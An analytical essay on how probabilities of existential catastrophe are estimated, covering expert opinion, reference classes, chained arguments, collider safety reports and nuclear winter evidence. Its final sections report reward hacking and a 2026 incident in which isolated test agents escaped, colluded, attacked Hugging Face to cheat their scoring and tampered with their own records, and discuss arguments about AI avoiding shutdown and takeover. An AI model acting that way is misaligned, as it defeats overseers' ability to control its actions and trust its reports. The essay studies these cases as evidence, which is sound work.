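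Researchers can use the same clear method and still disagree. Two groups of scientists estimated the chance that laboratory work on influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million, although both used the same simple model, which combines the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance that containment then fails.

Nearly half the sources in the review, including every source that discussed AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument. Pooling opinions can cancel out individual errors, but the result can depend on how they are combined. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that superintelligent AI arrives this century, and the chance that it kills everyone if it does. The first says 90 per cent and 1 per cent, the second 50 and 50, and the third 10 and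 90. The median answer to each question is 50 per cent, and multiplying the medians gives an overall risk of 25 per cent. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 0.9, 25 and 9 per cent, and the median of those is 9 per cent.

Structured elicitation is meant to improve experts' opinions before anyone combines them. In the Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer a set of questions, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons, and then answer again. Good questioning can also help. When the researcher David Manheim asked specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that it could happen. He explained that other natural events could be catastrophic, and asked what fundamental reason ruled this one out. Only one specialist still called it impossible, expecting public health measures always to be enough. The specialists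 still refused to let Manheim quote them, because they feared for their reputations. Published estimates may therefore be too low in a field where sounding alarmed is embarrassing, and too high in one where it attracts attention.

### Ord's estimates

The best-known individual judgements are Ord's, in *The Precipice*. Here are some of his estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

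| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Giant volcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| AI with aims that conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| All causes, including others not listed here | 1 in 6 |

His figure for AI is the product of two probabilities he discussed with Wiblin and colleagues. He put the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50 per cent, and the chance that they would then lose control at 20 per cent.

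Ord offers these numbers as a guide to the right order of magnitude, and says that each could easily be three times too high or too low. They also allow for people taking the dangers more seriously as the dangers grow. If his estimate were three times too high for AI and three times too low for nuclear war, the risk from AI would still be about eleven times as large. But the margin of three is also his own judgement, so a reader who doubts the estimates has no particular reason to trust it.

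### Which past cases count

Estimating a probability from past cases requires choosing which cases to count. A life insurer could count how many 60-year-olds die within a year, or 60-year-old smokers, or 60-year-old smokers who run marathons, and would get a different figure for each group. Philosophers call the group used to calculate the frequency a reference class, and the difficulty of choosing one the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That helps an insurer with millions of records, but the narrowest class for claim A, occasions on which people have built machines more capable than themselves, contains no cases.

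Here are two broader classes that someone could defend. The estimate for each assumes that the systems in claim A already exist and uses Laplace's rule of succession.

- **Technologies that transformed society.** The economist Richard Lipsey and two colleagues listed 24 of these, including farming, writing, the steam engine and the computer. None has taken control from humanity. The rule gives a chance of 1/26, or about 4 per cent, that the next one will.
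- **Meetings between our species and its relatives.** At least four other kinds of human were alive when *Homo sapiens* spread around the world: Neanderthals, Denisovans, and the small people of Flores and of Luzon. All four have disappeared, though Neanderthals and Denisovans left some of their genes in living people. The rule gives 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

Each class has a weakness. A steam engine has no aims and cannot plan. Neanderthals did not design their rivals, and some of the groups in the second class may have been dying out anyway. A critic of A will prefer the first class and a supporter the second, both with good reasons. Averaging the two figures would not help, because someone could add a third class and change the average. Anyone who bases a probability on a frequency should therefore name the classes they rejected and give the probability each would have produced.

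### Multiplying the steps

Breaking the claim into steps seems to offer a way out, since some steps may have better reference classes than the whole. Take six steps for A. Developers build the systems, the systems' aims conflict with ours, tests fail to reveal this, people give the systems wide access, the systems overcome resistance, and they keep control permanently. If each step has a probability of 0.8 once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is

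$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26$$

If each has a probability of 0.5, it is

$$0.5^6 \approx 0.016$$

Giving each step a probability of 0.8 results in an overall probability of 26 per cent, while giving each step 0.5 results in 1.6 per cent. Few people could say whether a step like "tests fail to reveal this" deserves 0.8 or 0.5.

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a chain of six premises to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent. A year later he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

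Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps gives the right answer only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each stage, which multiplies to about 2 per cent overall. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2 per cent was wrong, but the stages were clearly connected, because a candidate who survives the first few has shown strengths that will help him in the rest.

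The steps in A may be connected in the same way. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is, each step has a probability of 0.8, and if it isn't, each has a probability of 0.2. Taken separately, every step then has a probability of 0.5, which suggests an answer of 1.6 per cent. But the correct answer is

$$0.5 \times 0.8^6 + 0.5 \times 0.2^6 \approx 0.13$$

which is about eight times as high. Someone who reaches the fifth step should have noticed by then that they are probably in the world where control is hard.

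A chain also describes only one route. For instance, tests might reveal the conflicting aims, but a company under commercial pressure might release the system anyway. The third step is then unnecessary, and leaving it out doubles the 1.6 per cent. If there were ten independent routes of 1.6 per cent each, the chance that at least one led to catastrophe would be about 15 per cent. An analyst who wants a particular result can therefore lower the estimate by adding steps to the chain or raise it by adding routes.

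### Starting from doom

Most estimates assume that humanity will survive and look for ways in which it might not. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers, do the opposite. They start with an argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and then destroy humanity, and ask what could prevent this. They describe four "survival stories":

1. **Technical plateau:** Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
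2. **Cultural plateau:** Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. **Alignment:** AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
4. **Oversight:** Some systems have dangerous goals, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

Doom requires all four to fail. If *F*₁ means that the first story fails, and so on, then

$$P(\text{doom}) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\,P(F_3 \mid F_1, F_2)\,P(F_4 \mid F_1, F_2, F_3)$$

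With a 50 per cent chance of failure at each stage, the result is 6.25 per cent. With 10 per cent it is 0.01 per cent, and with 90 per cent it is 66 per cent. None of these figures is comparable with Ord's 1 in 10, because the model covers a much longer period. Svarc points out in *Defending Alignment* that the model's horizon is a few thousand years.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds*, accepts the formula but thinks that a 50 per cent chance of success at every stage is too optimistic. The best way to oversee powerful AI may well be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. He splits oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and treats the two as equally likely. The fourth stage matters only if alignment has already failed, so only the second kind can work. This lowers the chance that oversight succeeds from 50 to 25 per cent and raises the risk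 of doom from 6.25 to about 9.4 per cent. Also separating out methods that depend on a research ban raises the risk to 10.4 per cent.

Grossi is right that the stages are connected, but his figures depend on how many categories he uses. If he had found four equally likely kinds of oversight, only one of which needed aligned AI, the risk would have been 7.8 per cent. He acknowledges that treating unknown alternatives as equally likely is controversial.

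Grossi also considers survival stories that nobody has thought of. One extra story with an even chance of success would halve the risk to about 3.1 per cent, and four separate stories like it would reduce the risk to 0.4 per cent. Nobody has any basis for choosing between one and four, so Grossi doubts that we can give the risk either a number or a range unless we assume we know how much the unknown stories contribute.

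Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, makes the related objection that the method may overestimate the risk if its list of survival stories is incomplete. He gives the example of a world with many superhuman AI systems, where humanity may survive in a way that none of the four stories describes. An ordinary chain is biased towards underestimating the risk, because it leaves out routes to catastrophe. Using both methods at least shows how much an estimate depends on whether the estimator starts from survival or from catastrophe.

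The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), questions whether one success is enough. The model suits a sudden disaster caused by one powerful agent. But AI of ordinary ability might also gradually weaken banks, governments and armies as they come to depend on it, until a shock brings them down together. She compares this to a financial crisis, in which no single bank sets out to wreck the economy. A technical plateau, the first survival story, would not remove this danger, so humanity might still need the others. This is a good objection, though somebody would still have to show that such a collapse could be permanent.

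### Separating the story from the price

Every method so far depends on somebody having thought of the relevant possibilities. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a routine for finding more of them. It divides events into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. One group writes detailed stories of AI catastrophes, which moves events from the third class to the second. A separate group with insurance experience estimates how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. An agency then publishes the story and the revised estimate, and the process starts again.

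Their model comes from an American programme for terrorism insurance. In one exercise, the programme asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT had exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta and spread radioactive caesium about ten kilometres to the north-east. No such attack had happened, but the insurers could estimate the losses because they knew which buildings and workers they covered.

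In the simplest version of the mathematics, the total loss by time *t* is

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

Here *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes by time *t* and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. An insurer needs to know how often such events happen and how large the losses tend to be. With an existential catastrophe, the sum would stop at the first one.

Keeping the two groups apart is sensible because adding vivid detail to a story makes it more believable, even though it also makes the story less probable. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. Some estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations with the United States, while others estimated the probability of a break in relations for any reason. The estimates for the invasion scenario were higher.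 Someone who has just spent a month developing a catastrophe scenario is even less likely to estimate its probability impartially.

Carpenter and colleagues expect the routine to restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because someone has to price the implausible stories too. But separation removes only one source of error. The Atlanta exercise mainly involved estimating losses, which insurers know how to calculate, rather than the chance that terrorists would attack. An underwriter estimating the probability of claim A would have no more past cases to work from than anyone else.

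### When the argument itself is wrong

Some published probabilities are extremely small, and these raise a different problem. Suppose a careful report concludes that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and let *A* mean that the argument is sound (this has nothing to do with claim A). Then

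$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at about one in a billion. The report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about a thousand times the published figure.

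A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals do. They distinguish three places where an error can occur:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated from its loss of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which produces heat inside it.
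- **Model.** In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. Its designers understood the physics, but had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units. (Grossi's paper has a slip as well. He describes the rise from 6.25 to 9.4 per cent as roughly a third, when it is a half.)

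An error in an argument could just as easily make the true risk lower as higher when the estimate is a middling probability, but an estimate of one in a billion leaves hardly any room for the true risk to be lower. The same reasoning also applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. If an argument implies a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe but has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 20 per cent if it were flawed, the overall risk is about 91 per cent.

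The weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. If a proof of safety is flawed, we should go back to what we would have believed without it. For claim C, that includes the fact that nobody has ever found a dangerous strangelet. Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what value to use. One in 1,000 is only an illustration, and a critic who uses a much smaller number can make the second term negligible again.

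### The collider safety reports

The formula matters for C because physicists have given such small numbers for it. Two groups examined the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven before it began operating in 2000. One based its argument on the Moon's survival through 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays. The other, led by Arnon Dar, reasoned that strangelets made in space would get into new stars and destroy them, so astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. Dar's group concluded that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet was below 1 in 500 million per year.

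Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3 per cent. They also treat Tegmark and Bostrom's paper on observer selection, published five years after the collider started, as exposing a real flaw in the argument. If Thomas is right that survivors need not correct for observer selection, the argument did not have this flaw and the correction was itself a mistake.

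The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found plainer faults. Dar's group said their result made it safe to run the machine for 500 million years, but at the highest risk their limit allows, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63 per cent. The group that used the Moon gave several limits, depending on their assumptions. The weakest, for ten years of running, was about 1 in 10,000, and they wrote that it left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew such remarks and reduced the limit to 1 in 100,000. By then, as Kent understood it, the government had approved the machine partly on the basis of the first version. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version.

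These figures are limits and not estimates, as Kent stresses. The physicists looked for something they should have seen if the risk were above a certain size, and didn't see it. That is compatible with a risk of exactly zero, which is what current theory implies. But the limits depend on assumptions about how strangelets form and move, and neither group said how confident it was in those. (Kent's other complaint, that even a tiny chance of killing everyone has a large expected cost, is about what risk to accept.)

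In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano improved on earlier physicists' work when they studied whether the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, could make a dangerous black hole. They first argued that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that the Earth stopped without being destroyed. If both arguments failed, black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument applies even if the one before it fails, which is much more reassuring than one long argument that any error would invalidate.

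According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to justify a number that small. It is reasonable to be very confident that the collider is safe, but the number adds nothing to the three arguments.

### Is there any basis for a number?

In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the atomic bomb project. Compton said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Kent found no such figure in the scientists' analysis, and nothing from which one could be derived. When Kent enquired in 2000, Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top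 of his head".

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that probabilities of existential risk from AI are in much the same position. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways of justifying a forecast:

- An *inductive* estimate comes from the frequency of similar past events. There is no suitable reference class for an AI catastrophe.
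- A *deductive* estimate comes from a theory, as when a physicist calculates an asteroid's path. Nobody has such a theory of how AI and society will develop.
- A *subjective* estimate comes from someone's judgement. It deserves trust if the person has a good record on similar questions, but nobody has a record on extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that an ordinary forecasting record is a poor test of how well someone predicts rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of a hundred events whose true chance is 1 in 10,000. There is a 99 per cent chance that none of them happens, in which case his score will look excellent even though every estimate was a hundred times too high. They conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk.

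They are right about the single figures that people quote in interviews. The two reference classes for A gave 4 and 83 per cent, and we have no theory for choosing between them. But the lack of a good reference class is a matter of degree. Nobody has a long record of nuclear crises or a theory that predicts wars, yet governments reasonably judge that some confrontations are more dangerous than others. Their advisers would be less honest if they kept those judgements vague to avoid criticism.

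The best reply is to give a range instead of a single figure. In the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or black, a person can say that the chance of drawing yellow is between zero and two thirds. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. She keeps every figure that her evidence allows and uses Bayes' theorem to update each one as she learns more.

Giving a range is more honest, but evidence does not always narrow it. Suppose the range starts at 1 to 50 per cent, and we then observe something ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The range becomes 9 to 91 per cent, so its width grows from 49 percentage points to 82. If the range starts at 0 to 100 per cent, no evidence can move its ends. Someone therefore has to defend the ends chosen at the start, and Narayanan and Kapoor can ask where those came from.

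Ranges can also be very wide even after careful work. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, cite a fault-tree study that put the annual chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001 and 7 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence. Over a century, the low end implies a chance of about 1 in 1,000 and the high end a near certainty. Rowe and Beard argue that the high upper end is itself a reason to pay attention, though policymakers may ignore so wide a range because they think it shows that nobody knows anything. The argument holds only when evidence supports the upper end, as records of false alarms do here, because any invented danger would have a high upper end through ignorance alone.

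People use probabilities for different purposes. An insurer needs a fairly exact figure, but someone choosing which danger to study first needs only to know which is more likely. A person who refuses to put any number on one claim can still say that it is more likely than another.

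## Testing the claim before the catastrophe, or after it was averted

Evidence should be able to change the probability someone gives to a catastrophe. People can look for that evidence long before the catastrophe, because the reasoning behind a risk claim usually has other consequences that can be tested. An *intermediate prediction* is a prediction of one of these earlier consequences. For example, if the reasoning behind N is right, sunlight should heat thick black smoke from a large fire and make it rise, which researchers can check without burning a city.

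### How much a successful prediction counts

When someone observes what a claim predicted, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds on the claim by a single number:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Here *H* is the claim and *E* is the observation. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false.

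Suppose a person gives a claim a 5 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 19. Some observation has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Making the observation changes her odds to 1.5 to 19, or about 7 per cent. If the observation instead had a probability of only 0.1 when the claim is false, the ratio would be 9 and her confidence would rise to about 32 per cent. The claim predicts the observation equally well in both cases, but in the first case people who reject the claim also expect it.

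| Chance of the observation if the claim is false | Her confidence if she sees it | Her confidence if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 0.6% |

In each row, the average of the two results, weighted by how likely each is, equals the 5 per cent she started with. So anyone who expects to be more convinced whatever happens has made a mistake.

Several weak successes can add up. Three independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a probability of 5 per cent to 15 per cent. The observations have to be independent, so a third report of the same fault in a similar machine adds very little.

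An intermediate prediction also usually tests only one step of the argument. If the argument has four independent steps, each with an even chance of being true, proving one raises the overall chance only from 1 in 16 to 1 in 8. But disproving any step rules out that route to the catastrophe.

Philosophers disagree about whether a prediction counts for more if somebody made it before knowing the result, though most people would say it does. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, argues that being first has little value in itself and that what matters is whether the result follows from the theory or had to be built into it. For example, astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's laws allow. In 1915 Einstein derived the right amount from his new theory without adjusting anything, which was excellent evidence for the theory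 even though the fact was old. Syrjänen also argues that when many theorists compete for a long time, some of them will make striking predictions that come true by luck.

He is probably right about physics, where anyone can check the derivation. Claims about existential risk are much looser. Nobody can derive from A what a particular AI system will do next year, so after an incident its supporters and critics can both persuade themselves that they expected it. A dated prediction with a probability attached is the best record of what the claim implied. The record has to include failed predictions, because one of fifty commentators who each predict something different may well be right by accident.

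### Four decades of testing claim N

Sagan and his four colleagues gave N its first detailed numbers in 1983. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, their main case was a war of 5,000 megatons that produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke. They calculated that temperatures on the northern continents would fall to about −23°C. An American report in 1985 and an international one in 1986 expected drops of 10 to 20 degrees, which would still ruin harvests. Comparing the studies tested whether the predicted cooling depended on one simple model, but not how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, which every study had to assume.

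The oil fires in Kuwait in 1991 provided a test of that. Sagan appeared on American television on 22 January, when Iraqi forces set the first wells alight during the Gulf War. Zimmer (1992) reports that Sagan expected effects like those of the Tambora eruption, with failed harvests "in the cards" for South Asia. The Los Angeles Times (1991) set out the reasoning eight days later. The fires would send up much less material than the volcano had, and not as high, but the smoke would be much darker. In the worst case, sunlight at the ground would fall to about its 1816 level, and one night of frost could destroy Asia's rice.

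This was a fair test because others expected a different outcome. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘Nuclear Winter’ Fears Unfounded--Experts*, Larry Flak, an oil-drilling engineer, said at worst one or two million barrels a day would burn, with no great effect on the environment. Some atmospheric scientists thought rain would wash out the soot and winds would disperse the rest.

The fires were much bigger than Flak's worst case. Hobbs and Radke's *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* describes flights through the smoke in the spring, when about 4.6 million barrels a day were burning. The smoke blocked most of the sunlight over parts of the Gulf, but it stayed fairly low and soon left the air. According to the Orlando Sentinel's *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992), it was less black than scientists had expected, so it did not absorb enough heat to rise further. The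 monsoon was as strong as ever, and one scientist thought the smoke might even have increased the rain. The University of Alaska Geophysical Institute's *Consequences of Kuwait's Fires* reports that specialists who met six months after the fires began found no noticeable change in the climate. Sagan later admitted his forecast had been wrong.

The prediction failed because the smoke did not rise as expected. Zimmer explains that researchers on nuclear winter had assumed that 75 to 90 per cent of the smoke from a war would stay in the air, partly because they believed that oil and water don't mix. They also expected "self-lofting", in which sunlight warms black smoke, the smoke warms the surrounding air, and the rising air carries the smoke higher. Neither assumption held in Kuwait. But the ground did get cooler under the thickest smoke, as N would predict.

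A defender of N can reply that Kuwait had hundreds of separate well fires, while a burning city can produce a single firestorm that drives smoke much higher. That is true, but it would have been more convincing before the forecast failed. Suppose someone in January 1991 thought there was a 50 per cent chance that smoke from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere in large amounts, as N claims. If she had always considered oil wells a poor guide to cities, she might have thought the Kuwait fires had a 60 per cent chance of being harmless if N was right about smoke, and a 95 per cent chance if it was wrong. Once the fires proved harmless, her confidence in N's claim should have fallen to 39 per cent. Someone who had expected the fires to cause famine in Asia can't use the 60 per cent figure, because they must have thought harmless fires were less likely if N was right. If they had put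 that chance at 20 per cent, with the other figures the same, their confidence should have fallen to 17 per cent.

Flak deserves only part of the credit for being right. He expected little harm partly because he thought little oil would burn, but more than twice as much burned as he thought possible. The smoke did little harm because of its composition and because it stayed low.

### Smoke in the stratosphere

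The stratosphere is the dry layer of air that begins about 7 to 20 kilometres up, depending on latitude. It has almost no rain, so smoke that gets there can stay for years instead of days. For a long time after the Kuwait oil fires, it was reasonable to doubt that much smoke from fires on the ground would reach it.

Forest fires have since shown that smoke can do this. The National Academies report that smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–20 rose from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020 by self-lofting. A soot content of about 2.5 per cent was enough to explain how fast it rose. This is a success for N, because researchers had described the process before anyone had observed it on this scale, and people who took Kuwait as proof that smoke does not loft itself had no reason to expect it.

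The amount of smoke that would reach the stratosphere is much harder to estimate. The review committee estimated that the Australian fires produced about 7.5 million tonnes of fine particles, of which about 1.1 million tonnes reached the stratosphere. Allowing for the errors in both figures, it put the share at 28 per cent, give or take 27 percentage points. Dividing one central figure by the other gives only 15 per cent, but the average is higher because the total might be much smaller than 7.5 million tonnes, which would make the share very large. So the fires show that a substantial share of smoke can reach the stratosphere, but they give very little idea of what share to expect from a burning city.

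Discover's *Nuclear Winter Researcher* reports that Canadian fires in 2017 sent about 300,000 tons of smoke into the atmosphere, including 6,000 tons of soot. Scientists who expect a nuclear winter have estimated that a war between India and Pakistan would produce 15 million tons of smoke, 50 times as much.

Two groups have studied a regional war of this kind, and the National Academies compare their results. In 2007 Owen Toon and colleagues calculated that if two countries exploded 100 weapons, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, over crowded cities, the fires could produce up to about five million tonnes of soot. A companion study found that this much soot would cool the world by an average of 1.25°C. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues simulated how the fires would burn, assuming as much burnable material as in an American suburb. In their simulation, only about 0.2 million tonnes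 of soot rose above 12 kilometres, and they found no significant change in temperature.

The two groups in the nuclear winter dispute largely agree about how soot would affect the climate. When Reisner's group put five million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere of their own model, temperatures fell by as much as 2°C. The groups disagree about how much would burn and how high the soot would go. A crowded city may hold far more fuel than a suburb, and a hotter fire sends its smoke higher. Measurements of real cities and experiments with burning rubble might settle this, but better climate models would not.

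The review from 2025 is the latest full assessment. Its authors ran no models of their own and left out radioactive fallout. In their view, as the National Academies put it in the review's conclusion, scientists can simulate the climate fairly well, but they understand much less about how a war would go, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. This is how the evidence now stands for each link of N:

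| Link | What has tested it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Many cities burn. | Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The fire in Nagasaki covered only about a quarter of the area. | How much fuel modern cities hold, and how well rubble burns. |
| Smoke reaches the upper atmosphere. | Kuwait counted against it, and forest fires count in favour. | How much of the smoke would be soot, and how much of it rain would remove. |
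| The ground cools. | Volcanic eruptions, and agreement between climate models. | How clouds and oceans would respond to so much smoke. |
| Harvests fail. | Cold summers after eruptions. | How crops cope with sudden cooling. Most research is about gradual warming. |
| Most people starve. | Nothing on this scale. | How governments, markets and families would behave. |

The National Academies stress that the uncertainties accumulate from one link to the next, and note that many earlier studies assumed wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than now exist. The largest of the Academies' own four scenarios has 2,000. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided. The evidence strongly supports a narrower conditional claim than N, that the world would cool enough to damage harvests if several million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere.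 We don't yet know whether a war would put that much soot there, or whether most of humanity would starve.

### AI incidents as evidence for claim A

People who worry about AI made some of their predictions well before there was anything to observe. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it achieve that goal. In 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities warned about "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. AI systems have since done this many times.

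But critics of A also expected reward hacking. A similar problem occurs in schools that teach to the test, where a score replaces the real aim. Someone who regards AI as an ordinary technology with ordinary faults can still predict that it will exploit badly designed tests. These incidents are therefore like the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. They show that one step of A can happen, but give only slight support to A as a whole.

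A more serious incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) could break into software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. They recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, and some also tampered with the records of what they had done.

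The incident is relevant to several of the steps in claim A described earlier. The agents pursued an aim their developers had not intended, worked together against their instructions, and tried to deceive the system that would score them. But they were not trying to gain control of anything beyond the test and what might help them pass it, and they lost their access within days. The incident therefore provides no evidence that AI systems could overcome determined resistance or keep power permanently.

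Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had wrongly assumed a few agents broke out separately and were trying to steal the answers. They already had a way to work out the answers, and were trying to fool a check that they mistakenly believed the scorer would make. She was also surprised that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others.

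If someone who takes A seriously was surprised, A can't have predicted the incident in any detail. The incident may still be evidence for A, because it could be unlikely either way but much more likely if A is true. If its probability was 0.2 given A and 0.05 otherwise, it would raise the probability of A from 5 per cent to about 17 per cent. But nobody wrote these figures down beforehand, and people choosing them now know what happened and will tend to pick ones that suit their side.

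A commenter on Cotra's post suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents may only have been trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information were useful ways to do it. This is plausible, but it is not really an alternative to A, because Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into a calculator is also only trying to complete its task. The real disagreement is whether developers can correct this behaviour as they correct other faults, or whether it will get worse and harder to detect as systems become more capable.

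The investigators did not try to settle that. METR list three questions they left out: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour and could be changed to prevent it. These are the questions that matter most for A. The circumstances were also unusual, because the agents had been told to hack something and many had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible to do honestly. The investigators had more than a thousand very long records to read, and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

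Cotra draws a much stronger conclusion. She feels that, compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier, the incident is more than halfway to a full takeover. "Halfway" is hard to interpret, since nobody has a scale for this and the remaining steps may be much harder than those already taken. But she also predicts that within about six months, the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it going. This is a dated intermediate prediction, and most critics of A would probably give it a low probability. Since it concerns what agents *could* do, researchers can test it in a closed environment. If agents fail badly at this in early 2027, her view should lose some credibility. Finding no hidden operation inside an AI company would be weaker evidence against it, because a successful one would be hidden.

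Another good test would be to train agents not to cheat wherever developers know how to check, and then see whether they cheat elsewhere. If cheating is an ordinary fault, it should decline in both places. Supporters of A should expect it to decline mainly where the agents think somebody will notice. Both sides could write down their probabilities before the test.

### A tournament about the end of the world

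In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to compare two kinds of forecaster. About half of its roughly 170 participants were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions. The rest were specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and disease.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes how the forecasting tournament worked. Participants first answered questions alone, then discussed them with a group of their own kind, and later with a group of the other kind. They could revise their forecasts at each stage, and at the end they saw what other groups had said. There were 59 questions, and many people spent dozens of hours on them. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, but they couldn't do this for extinction because no one would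 be alive to receive a prize if it happened. On some questions they instead rewarded people for correctly guessing what others would forecast, which encourages careful thought but measures agreement rather than accuracy.

The median superforecaster gave human extinction by 2100 a probability of about 1 per cent, and the median expert about 6 per cent. Months of argument did little to bring their forecasts closer. The two groups disagreed less about smaller disasters, which are more like events on record. For a genetically engineered disease that kills more than 1 per cent of humanity by 2100, the median was 4 per cent among superforecasters and 10.25 per cent among experts. Clancy estimates that for such biological dangers, the experts' forecasts imply an annual risk of death about 20 times as high as the superforecasters', and an annual risk of extinction about 140 times as high.

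In 2025 the institute scored the forecasts that had come due. Neither group was clearly more accurate overall, and the more accurate forecasters did not give noticeably higher or lower estimates of the long-term risk. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. For example, superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts an 8.6 per cent chance, that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' systems did so in July of that year.

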